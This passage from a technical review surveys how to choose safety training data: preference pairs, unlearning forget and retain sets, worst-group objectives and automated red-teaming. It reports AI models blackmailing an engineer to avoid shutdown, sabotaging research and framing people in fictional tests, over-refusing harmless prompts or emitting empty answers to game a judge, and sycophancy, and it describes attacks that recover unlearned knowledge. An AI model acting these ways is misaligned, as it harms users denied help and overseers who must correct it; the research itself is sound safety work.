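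The factor $p(1-p)$ also gives low priority to the most dangerous pairs, such as a refusal and instructions for making a nerve agent, because nearly everyone will prefer the refusal. The developer can label these obvious pairs without paying annotators, but the model may still need to train on them. As with refusals, training changes the model most when it currently gets the example wrong, so the developer can train on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

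Developers who train on machine-labelled pairs already favour clear contrasts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) generated several answers to each safety prompt, had a judge score them from 1 to 5, and paired the best with the worst. It kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and the scores differed by at least 1. The minimum score matters for harmlessness because a preference label only ranks one answer above the other. If both answers explain how to steal a car, DPO can make the less detailed explanation more likely. The report also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits the effect of the judge's bias towards longer answers.

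The most direct safety test also used already-labeled pairs, so it shows how to save training time but not annotation. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) represented each pair by the difference between the hidden states of its two answers, then selected for log-determinant from 259,000 safety pairs. The table gives attack success averaged over four tests.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
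|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 random | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| 10,000 representatives of clusters | 9.3% | 28.7% |
| 10,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 4.4% | 23.5% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

A version that ranked pairs by the strength of their differences, without the log-determinant term, was 4.8 points worse on Llama with 10,000 pairs but only 0.5 points worse with 30,000. The pattern on Gemma was similar. Variety seems to matter more as the budget shrinks, though even 10,000 pairs is far above the budgets of most small developers. The tests count every harmful answer equally, so they don't show whether the remaining failures were mild.

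A developer can account for severity in the trace criterion by giving dangerous prompts more weight in $I$. Suppose 99% of harmful requests are for insults and 1% are for nerve agents, each label is equally informative, and labels on one kind reveal nothing about the other. The best number of labels for each kind is proportional to the square root of its weight. If the weights match how often each request occurs, nerve agents get 18 of 200 labels. If the developer also counts an error about nerve agents as 1,000 times as serious, nerve agents get 152. The square-root rule holds only under these simple assumptions, and nobody has tested this weighting on a language model.

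Developers also need to change how they measure success. In one of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness runs, Gemma 2B's answers averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The model's win rate, as scored by the Beaver judge, rose from 50% to over 70%, perhaps because an empty answer can't be harmful. In the DOG-DPO experiments, a rival method that used a trial DPO run to filter the pairs cut attack success on an 8-billion-parameter model to zero on three tests, but the model refused 39% of a set of harmless prompts. Besides the usual checks for over-refusal and capability loss, a developer needs a separate test for severe harm. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one dangerous prompt in 1,000, a developer would have to test about 3,000 such prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophic answer.

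## Choosing what to put in the forget and retain sets

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a clever prompt may bring it out. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge, and the developer has to choose both a forget set and a retain set to protect everything else. On current benchmarks, a small random forget set works about as well as the full one. Selection seems to matter more for limiting damage to other knowledge. No experiment has yet shown whether knowledge of rare hazards remains after unlearning with a selected forget set.

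### The unlearning objective

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as it loses other knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

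They tested two methods. Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's hidden states. At one layer, it pushes the hidden state $h_\theta(t)$ of each token in a forget text towards a random vector $u$, scaled by $c$. On retain texts, it holds the hidden state close to its original value $h_0(t)$:

$$\ell_f=\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_r=\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

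Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. Its retain loss is the ordinary next-token loss, and its forget loss is

$$\ell_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The gradient of this NPO loss weights each text by $2\sigma(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0))$, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. Gradient ascent, an older method that maximises the ordinary training loss on the forget set, keeps this weight at 1 and can wreck the model.

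### Thirty articles instead of 600

Pal and colleagues used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The standard forget set for its biology part, WMDP-Bio, contains 600 articles. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 100% minus the model's accuracy on the questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an effectiveness of 75%. They checked for damage with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in many subjects. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, with the standard deviation over five random draws.

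| Forget set | RMU: effectiveness | RMU: MMLU | NPO: effectiveness | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.35 | 58.48 | 35.35 | 58.48 |
| All 600 articles | 69.46 | 57.48 | 74.11 | 52.20 |
| 60 random | 72.43 ± 1.34 | 56.66 ± 0.24 | 74.50 ± 1.22 | 50.69 ± 2.85 |
| 30 random | 72.03 ± 1.78 | 56.69 ± 0.44 | 72.47 ± 1.23 | 54.12 ± 0.56 |
| 30 with the largest gradients | 72.59 | 56.78 | 75.19 | 56.55 |
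| 30 at a typical distance from their cluster's centre | 73.78 | 56.90 | 71.72 | 56.18 |
| 30 that the model had memorised best | 69.48 | 57.29 | 70.91 | 55.67 |

With RMU, a random 5% of the articles did as well as the full set, and more sophisticated selection methods mostly stayed within the spread of random selection. With NPO, however, all three selection methods kept 1.6 to 2.4 more points on MMLU than random selection at 30 articles, well outside the spread of the random runs. But each figure averages only two runs, and at 60 articles the differences were within the noise.

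Random draws were less dependable on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and the Harry Potter books. After RMU on 5% of the news articles, the score for remaining knowledge of the forgotten news averaged 12.95, compared with 54.68 for the full set (lower is better). But the standard deviation was 17.17, so a developer who draws only one subset can't count on a result near the average.

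Using fewer articles saved little computation on WMDP. Pal and colleagues trained RMU on all 600 articles once, on 60 articles ten times, on 30 articles 20 times and on six articles 100 times, so the model processed 600 articles' worth of text in every case. With six articles, forgetting matched the full set only after more than 70 passes. That is at least 420 articles' worth of training, so using 99% fewer articles reduced computation by at most 30%. Using fewer articles mainly saves expert time, because a specialist can check 30 articles much faster than 600.

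### Keywords and relearning

To explain why so few articles are enough, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease. They ran unlearning on only those words, in their original order, for 300 passes. This produced most of the effect of the articles the words came from. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of the full set's keywords, so the model reached the same test score without training on most of them.

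One passage in the forget set describes the bacteria that cause urinary infections, which is ordinary medical knowledge. When the researchers gave the unlearned models the start of this passage, the models continued it with gibberish. The models may have learned to fail whenever they see biomedical vocabulary. The benchmark result is less impressive because the WMDP questions can't distinguish this from a loss of hazardous knowledge. MMLU wouldn't reveal much of this damage either, because most of its questions aren't about biology.

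The keyword explanation also suggests that unlearning only selected tokens in each text could reduce the damage, which is the approach *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) takes. On news articles and on facts about fictitious authors, this preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept than unlearning whole texts did, with comparable forgetting.

Models trained on small forget sets resisted adversarial prompts about as well as the model trained on a large one. Pal and colleagues attacked the RMU models with automatically generated prefixes designed to recover the unlearned knowledge. Unlearning effectiveness fell by 21.75 points for the model that had unlearned 600 articles and by 20.74 points for those that had unlearned 30.

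Further fine-tuning was a bigger problem. The researchers trained NPO models on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news headlines, and some of the biology knowledge returned although the new data was unrelated. In some cases, most clearly with the mathematics problems, it returned faster and more completely in models unlearned with a small forget set. Pal and colleagues suggest that the new data outweighs a smaller forget set. Another possibility is that repeating the same few texts ties the forgetting to narrow cues, which later training easily disturbs. The weakness may depend on the method, since *SHRED* (2026) reports robust unlearning from small forget sets when each training step uses only a few examples.

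A developer who releases the model's weights, or lets customers fine-tune it, therefore has a good reason to use more than the minimum number of examples. The minimum is easier to justify for a model that nobody else can train.

### Pruning outliers to limit damage

Removing part of the forget set can also protect the model's other knowledge. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) looked for properties of a forget set that predict how much damage unlearning will do. The best predictor was hidden-state variance, which measures how widely the examples are spread in the model's hidden states. Across topics, its correlation with the model's remaining utility was −0.714. The model's confidence in the facts (−0.021) and the similarity between the forget set's gradients and those of MMLU questions (−0.020) had practically no correlation with the damage.

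The topics may differ in other ways too, so they tested the idea by removing the most unusual examples:

1. Compute the hidden state at the last token of each question, in the second-to-last layer.
2. Split the examples repeatedly at random values of randomly chosen features, until each example is alone. An unusual example needs fewer splits to isolate.
3. Repeat this many times, average the number of splits for each example, and remove the 10% that are easiest to isolate.
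4. Unlearn using the remaining 90%.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and six topics of around 400 simple facts each, such as the city where a university is headquartered. The first three columns of the table show how much of the correct answer the model still gives after ten passes of gradient ascent. Model utility combines the probabilities the model assigns to correct answers. The last column gives the area under the curve of utility against forgetting throughout training, so it doesn't depend on when training stops.

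| Facts used for unlearning | Forget set | Related facts | Retain set | Model utility | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.546 | 0.433 | – |
| All | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 0.182 | 0.343 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.211 | 0.353 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.387 |

At similar forgetting, UPCORE kept a utility of 0.350, compared with 0.211 for random selection. This comparison at a single checkpoint overstates the usual advantage. Utility is a harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to its lowest component, and the gain over all of training was only 0.034. On a set of trivia questions, the area under the curve was 0.147 for UPCORE and 0.136 for random selection. The gain still seems real, since UPCORE also beat random selection with NPO and with a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know".

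The model lost most of its knowledge of related facts, which is a more serious concern. Its score on them fell from 0.820 to 0.190 even with UPCORE. Pruning outliers reduced the damage only slightly.

### Building both sets from a few examples

The experiments so far start from an existing forget set. In practice, a developer may have only a few harmful outputs and a large, unsorted training corpus. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this case called RASLIK. It builds the forget set from the training examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the harmful outputs, and the retain set from the examples whose gradients are most opposed to them.

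RASLIK scores each example separately, so it can choose near-duplicates. Examples that oppose the harmful outputs may also be a poor sample of what the model should keep. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, address both problems in six steps, using compressed gradients of the kind described earlier:

1. Average the gradients of 10 or 20 seed examples that show the unwanted behaviour. This gives the forget direction $g_f$.
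2. Find the examples whose gradients are closest to $g_f$ by cosine similarity, and keep four times as many as the forget set needs.
3. Choose the forget set from these by matching pursuit. Take the example that best matches $g_f$, subtract its contribution, take the example that best matches the remainder, and so on. The weights can't be negative, so no example can enter the set by cancelling out another.
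4. For every example outside the pool from step 2, remove the part of its gradient $g_x$ that lies along the forget direction:

$$g_x^\perp=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f$$

5. Group these reduced gradients into 10 or 20 clusters.
6. Use matching pursuit to choose ten examples from each cluster whose combined gradient is close to the cluster's average. These form the retain set.

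Suppose the forget direction is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and three candidates have gradients $(1,\,0)$, $(0.98,\,-0.20)$ and $(0,\,1)$. Their cosine similarities to the forget direction are 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60, so RASLIK would choose the first two, whose gradients are nearly the same. Matching pursuit takes the first with a weight of 0.8, which leaves $(0,\,0.6)$. It then takes the third, which points in exactly that direction, because the second points slightly away from it.

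Step 4 affects only which examples the method selects. Training still uses their full gradients, including the part along the forget direction, so an example in the retain set can still work against forgetting. However, the pool from step 2 should already contain the worst cases.

Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 Harry Potter texts among 15,000 general instructions, and 200 WMDP-Bio questions among 20,000 medical ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on these mixtures, then used RMU, NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff to unlearn the hidden examples. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. GRACE found 82% of the hidden biology examples with Llama, compared with 62% for RASLIK and 56% for an embedding search. It found 47% of the Harry Potter texts, slightly fewer than the embedding search. The table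 averages the published results over both models and both mixtures.

| How the two sets were chosen | Forget quality | Model utility | Model utility without GradDiff | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| Embedding search | 0.979 | 0.351 | 0.404 | 44.2 |
| RASLIK | 0.978 | 0.309 | 0.345 | 34.6 |
| GRACE | 0.976 | 0.394 | 0.409 | 44.3 |

All three selection methods produced practically the same forgetting, and GRACE clearly preserved more of the model than RASLIK did. Its advantage over the embedding search came almost entirely from GradDiff. With the other three unlearning methods, utility was 0.409 for GRACE and 0.404 for the embedding search, even though GRACE has to compute a gradient for every example in the corpus. Their MMLU averages were also equal, but GRACE was about four points better on the Harry Potter mixture and about four points worse on the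 medical one.

Bushipaka and colleagues also didn't compare GRACE with a random draw. The fairest random baseline would use the seed examples and a few more confirmed ones as the forget set, and a random sample of the corpus as the retain set. This baseline might be hard to beat, given how well 30 random articles worked on WMDP.

### What to put in the retain set

GRACE's choice of retain set mattered more than its choice of forget set. Bushipaka and colleagues swapped the sets between GRACE and RASLIK, using Llama and SimNPO. Replacing RASLIK's retain set with GRACE's raised utility by 0.05 on average, while replacing the forget set raised it by only 0.015. Removing the clustering step made no difference with SimNPO and lowered utility by 0.01 to 0.02 with RMU, so a developer could probably skip it.

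Liu and colleagues report the only comparison with a random retain set. They kept RASLIK's forget set but drew the retain set at random for each of eight combinations of model, dataset and unlearning method. RASLIK's own retain set gave better forgetting and retention in four combinations. In the other four, it was better on one measure and worse on the other.

A retain set of general text can apparently be very small. *RA²* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 56.56 with 500 passages and 56.03 with 25, using the same total amount of training. Scores on subjects close to the forgotten one changed by up to about ten points in either direction, with no clear pattern.

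General text is also easier to collect. The large drop on related facts in the UPCORE experiments, where Patil and colleagues used an unrelated topic as the retain set, suggests that most of the retain budget should go to subjects next to the forgotten one. Neighbouring examples mark where forgetting should stop, much as benign lookalikes mark where refusal should stop in refusal training. In support of this, Bushipaka and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model that forgets a person also tends to lose similarly phrased facts, and that a retain set with several kinds of neighbour preserves more than a set with only one.

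For hazardous biology, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a retain set that contains both harmless academic papers from the same field and general encyclopaedia articles.

### The conflict over outliers

UPCORE removes the most unusual examples from the forget set, whereas the determinant in optimal design theory tends to favour them. *PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) unlearns only unusual examples, meaning those the model is least confident about. It tests this on image classifiers and measures success by how closely the result resembles a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model still recognised most typical images, because it had been trained on many similar ones, and made most of its new mistakes on unusual images. On one image dataset, unlearning only the half of the forget set that the model was less confident about raised the similarity score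 from 74.0 to 96.1 out of 100. With gradient ascent, the same rule changed the score by less than 0.2 points.

The two rules serve different purposes. A person who asks for their data to be deleted wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Such a model would still know typical facts from other sources, so unlearning only has to remove the unusual ones. A developer removing a dangerous subject wants the typical facts removed too, even if the model could have learned them elsewhere.

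For hazardous knowledge, neither rule is safe on its own, because an example can be an outlier for two opposite reasons. It may not belong in the forget set, like the passage on urinary infections, so removing it protects useful knowledge. Or it may be the only text about a rare and particularly dangerous agent. The method finds outliers using only hidden states, so it can't distinguish these cases.

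Patil and colleagues argue that the model forgets the pruned examples anyway, because forgetting spreads within a topic. Their tests mostly supported this. After unlearning on the rest of the topic, the score on the pruned facts fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent and to 0.231 with NPO. For a topic with 400 facts, 40 of them pruned, about two pruned facts survived gradient ascent and about nine survived NPO. That may be acceptable for the locations of universities, but not if one of the nine were a step in making a nerve agent. Hazardous outliers may also survive more often, since a rare agent can have less in common with the rest of its forget set than one university has with another.

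Small random sets have a similar weakness. If six of the 600 WMDP articles cover a rare agent, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them 73% of the time.

A developer can give examples less weight instead of removing them. *GUARD* (2025) weights each forget example according to how much its gradient overlaps with the average gradient of the retain set. A rare hazard then keeps some influence, but this method doesn't measure danger either. With a small budget, it makes more sense to use the outlier score to choose which examples a specialist reads. In a forget set of 600 articles, the specialist would have to read 60, remove the harmless ones and make sure the dangerous ones stay in.

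### Testing whether rare hazardous knowledge survives

The standard benchmark score would probably miss knowledge of a rare hazard that survived unlearning. Suppose 1% of the questions concern one agent, and the model still answers all of those correctly but guesses on the rest. Its accuracy would be 25.75% instead of 25%, a difference smaller than the spread between random draws. Scoring those questions separately wouldn't help much, because 1% of WMDP-Bio's roughly 1,200 questions is only 12, and luck can move a guessing model's score on 12 four-option questions by about 25 points in either direction.

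A suitable test would have to measure each kind of hazard separately:

1. Have specialists sort the knowledge to be removed into kinds and write at least 50 questions for each, including the rare ones. Drop any question that the model can't answer before unlearning.
2. Build three forget sets of the same size: a random one, one without the outliers, and one with guaranteed places for the rare kinds. Use the same retain set and the same amount of training for all three, and repeat the test with several random draws.
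3. Report the score for each kind, especially the worst one. With 50 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 13% and 37%, while one that still knows half the answers will score about 62%.
4. Ask the questions again in other forms, such as open questions and disguised requests. Then fine-tune the model on a few hundred unrelated examples and repeat the test, since knowledge that returns this easily was never really gone.
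5. Ask harmless questions that use the same technical vocabulary. A model that fails these as well has probably learned to break down on certain words.

Researchers can run a safer version with invented facts. They would train a model on several large groups of fictitious facts and one very small group, then try to remove all of them. A second model, never trained on the small group, would show what complete forgetting looks like. If using a forget set without outliers left the first model scoring higher than the second on the small group, even though its average score looked fine, developers should not prune outliers automatically when the subject is dangerous.

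## Whether the gains hold outside the candidate pool

A developer can reserve places for a rare hazard only if the candidate pool contains examples of it. When a model still fails after safety training, the selection rule may have skipped useful examples, or the pool may never have contained any. If the pool had none, changing the selection rule won't help, and the developer has to find or write new examples or rely on the model generalizing from other kinds of request.

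### Skipped examples and missing examples

Suppose a pool of 5,000 harmful prompts includes 50 about nerve agents and none written in cipher. After training on 100 examples from the pool, the model still answers both kinds of prompt. A quota for nerve-agent prompts would probably help, but a quota for cipher prompts could not be filled from this pool.

To tell the two cases apart, the developer can train once on the whole pool. Let $H_g(S)$ be the rate of harmful answers to requests of kind $g$ after training on the chosen set $S$, and $H_g(D)$ the rate after training on the whole pool $D$. Then

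$$H_g(S)=\big[H_g(S)-H_g(D)\big]+H_g(D)$$

The bracket is roughly what a better selection or a bigger budget could recover. If training on the whole pool instead of the chosen set lowers the nerve-agent rate from 40% to 5%, the pool has the right material for nerve agents. It probably lacks the right material for ciphers if the cipher rate only falls from 60% to 55%. In the UnsafeChain experiment, the smallest model gained nothing from 1,000 hard prompts but became much safer with all 13,604, so the pool did contain what it needed.

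This check can mislead if the pool contains bad answers, as BeaverTails does, or if the training method is at fault. The developer should also read the pool examples closest to each failing prompt.

Data cleaning can also create gaps, because a pipeline that drops every prompt without an acceptable answer tends to lose the hardest ones. *Safety for Whom?* keeps such prompts and completes their data, which reduced the remaining failures to 79 prompts (0.20%).

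### When users look for the gaps

Average attack success is a reasonable target if harmful requests keep arriving in the same proportions as in the test. But people who want a harmful answer change their requests until something works, and they share what they find. Suppose a developer is choosing between two training sets and tests the model trained on each with ten equally common kinds of request. Set A leaves nine kinds at 1% attack success and one at 40%. Set B leaves all ten at 6%.

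| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten kinds | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Worst kind | 40% | 6% |
| Chance of success for a user who tries each kind once | 45% | 46% |
| Attack success once half of all harmful requests use the worst kind | 20.5% | 6% |

Set A has the better average, and a user who tries everything once without knowing where the gap is does about equally well against either model. The difference appears once the gap becomes known. A worst-group objective accounts for this by minimising the highest rate instead of the average:

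$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\max_g\;H_g(S)$$

This objective is harder to optimise. Suppose the model fails equally often on fraud and weapons requests, and training on one kind doesn't help with the other. Adding an example of either kind alone leaves the other kind's failure rate where it was, so the worst rate doesn't change and the example scores zero. Adding one of each does lower the worst rate, so the pair scores well. The score is therefore not submodular, and the 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply. A practical substitute is to train, measure each kind separately, and give the next block of examples to the kind with the highest failure rate.

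The worst rate is also a noisy measure. If 20 kinds of request all have a true rate of 5% and the developer tests 30 prompts of each, there is a 71% chance that at least one kind will show a rate of 13% or more. The developer should retest the kind that looks worst on new prompts before spending more of the budget on it.

A compromise between the average and the worst group comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each benchmark $b$, they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

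$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

and took the geometric mean over several benchmarks, counting it as zero if any benchmark failed to improve. In one experiment, the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in the data that a model processes. The winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The ordinary average of these figures is 20.3%, which looks like progress, while the geometric score is zero.

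Three more teams of agents each optimised for one test of harmful requests. All three improved on their own test, but the average change on tests they hadn't optimised for was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents optimised for three to five benchmarks together, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of failure.

A worst-group objective still covers only the groups the developer has thought of. If nobody has listed harmful requests written in cipher as a group, the model can answer all of them even when the worst measured failure rate is low.

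### Training on examples unlike the test

Anthropic found a large gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In fictional tests where the models could use tools to act on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the gap in training. They suggest that in situations far from its safety training, a model falls back on patterns from pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

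The researchers compared several ways to fill the gap, using Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test averaged results across three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. For an improved version, the researchers added instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values while it wrote the answers, then removed those instructions before training. In the last set, the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice.

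| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas had not reduced misalignment. The production models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models differ in many other ways, so this is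 weaker evidence.)

Three million tokens is near the top of the range for a small budget. The dilemma transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, and the published sample of the advice data is roughly 1,000 tokens long, so the set probably contained between 1,000 and 3,000 conversations.

Examples so unlike the test may have worked better for two reasons. A model can fit thousands of similar dilemmas by learning to recognise the setup, such as an agent with a strong goal and a tempting shortcut, and behaving well whenever it appears, which works only in the test. Advice to a power-grid engineer shares almost nothing with the blackmail test except the principles involved, so if training on it improves the test result, the model has probably learned something about those principles.

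The other reason is that the answers include the reasoning behind the good behaviour. If the model behaves well by just ignoring a chance to cheat, little of the text it trains on is about why cheating would be wrong. An answer that gives the reasons trains the model on arguments that apply in many other settings. The researchers' other tests support this explanation. They put each advice answer through a final rewrite, using the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. When they instead skipped the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, higher than with the full process but within the margin of error.

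The answers in the two sets also came from different procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test. Knowledge of the problem shaped the advice set too. The model that generated it started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

Even so, the result is a warning about selection methods that look for examples similar to a target. If the pool contained both kinds of example and the blackmail test were the target, a method based on hidden states, such as RDS+, would probably favour the dilemmas that resemble the test. A developer using such a method should include several dissimilar tests in the target and hold others out of the target.

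Kutasov and colleagues also widened a pool without writing new requests. They kept the wording of existing harmful chat requests and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with longer and more varied background instructions. Mixing these into reinforcement learning made behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, though the gain was small.

Training on documents had more mixed results. In the same work, a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The larger collections had about 300 million tokens, far more than a small budget allows. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on a different set of documents affected behavior close to the documents' subject matter, but the effects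 tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned ones.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same examples can also have different effects on different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models generalised to different values.

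### Enlarging the pool automatically

Automated searches can find kinds of failure that the developer didn't think of. One model proposes requests, the model under test answers them, and a judge records which answers are bad. Unless corrected, the search tends to return many versions of the same easy failure. *Active Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes the tested model after each round, so that requests that worked before stop working and the search has to find new ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that relying on a single searching model restricts the range of styles and risks, and its method rewards variety as well as success.

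The most useful prompts for a developer to find are ones that real users might send. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of ordinary queries that make a model break its rules. They point out that fixed tests miss rare failures and that searches for individual prompts often produce strings nobody would type.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) tested whether training on the prompts its system generates helps with kinds of failure left out of the training data. The system starts from a single bad answer and proposes related kinds of request, using the failure rates so far to decide what to try next. Each of ten rounds produced five or six kinds, with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts per kind. That made about 1,000 to 1,200 prompts of each type. The system set aside about 10% of the kinds for testing, choosing ones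 that differed clearly from the rest. It then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a mixture of harmful prompts, harmless counterparts and ordinary data, adjusting the mixture over 30 trials.

One target was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. On held-out kinds of sycophancy, the trained model failed on 5.3% of prompts and was needlessly defensive on 1.1% of harmless ones. On an independent sycophancy test, the failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%. Fine-tuning on an existing public sycophancy dataset made the model worse on both the familiar and the held-out kinds.

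Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting disguised harmful requests by difficulty. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, without adapting the search, and kept the 10% that drew the worst answers. The resulting model failed on 19% of prompts of familiar kinds and 12.7% of prompts of held-out kinds, both above the 5% target.

These results support enlarging the pool, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The system tuned its training settings over 30 trials, while the random mixtures it was compared with all used one hand-tuned set. The held-out kinds also came from the same search as the training data, so the independent test is stronger evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system had to use 85% ordinary data to protect the model's abilities, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 points.

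In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its safety training. The best set, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, brought the model to 65% on an audit of ten kinds of failure, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for so few examples, but the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts scored on the same audit.

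### A fair test of a selection rule

Most of the comparisons with random selection in earlier sections leave out at least one control that could change the result. A fair test would have these steps:

1. **Hold out whole kinds.** With 14 harm categories and four request styles, the developer could keep three categories and one style out of the pool. Training then covers 33 of the 56 combinations. Of the rest, nine are new only in category, 11 only in style, and three in both. The selection rule must not use the held-out prompts, even as reference examples for gradients or hidden states.
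2. **Give random selection the same advantages.** If the rule considers only refusals, or drops prompts the model already handles, the random baseline should draw from the same filtered pool and use the same answers.
3. **Repeat over random seeds.** If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs of each method leave an uncertainty of about ±4.4 points in the difference, and 20 runs reduce it to ±1.9. A rule that always picks the same examples needs a different random part of the pool each time.
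4. **Match the training.** Each method should get the same number of training steps, about the same number of tokens, and equal effort in tuning the settings.
5. **Count the cost of selection.** Suppose a checked example costs $5 and scoring the pool costs $100. The rule's 100 examples should then compete against 120 random ones.
6. **Report over-refusal and capability loss** with attack success for every run, and show each held-out kind separately.

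Li and colleagues used a small version of step 1 to test their method for skipping damaging tokens. They left privacy violations out of the harmful data used to learn which tokens to skip, then added harmful privacy examples to the fine-tuning data. The model stayed much safer than under ordinary fine-tuning. One held-out category is a start, but privacy may resemble the other categories more than, say, financial advice does.

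Tuning the training settings can matter more than selecting the examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on their random mixture with settings chosen for Qwen, accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A developer who compared that run with a tuned run on selected examples would wrongly credit the selection rule for avoiding a collapse that the settings caused.

Without step 6, blanket refusal can look like generalisation. In *Safety for Whom?*, training only on harmful political prompts reduced unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but at the same checkpoint, false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when their agents optimised one benchmark of harmful requests. Methods that failed the over-refusal check achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

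The capability test has to be large enough to detect a realistic loss. Chen and colleagues used 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, and they estimated that a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. For all ten kinds of failure, their reported methods lowered scores for following precise instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. If two models score about 70%, measuring their difference to within 2 points takes about 4,000 questions, or fewer if the developer compares their answers question by question. The developer should also read some of the answers, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that fine-tuned models sometimes write incoherent text that a safety judge can't rate reliably.

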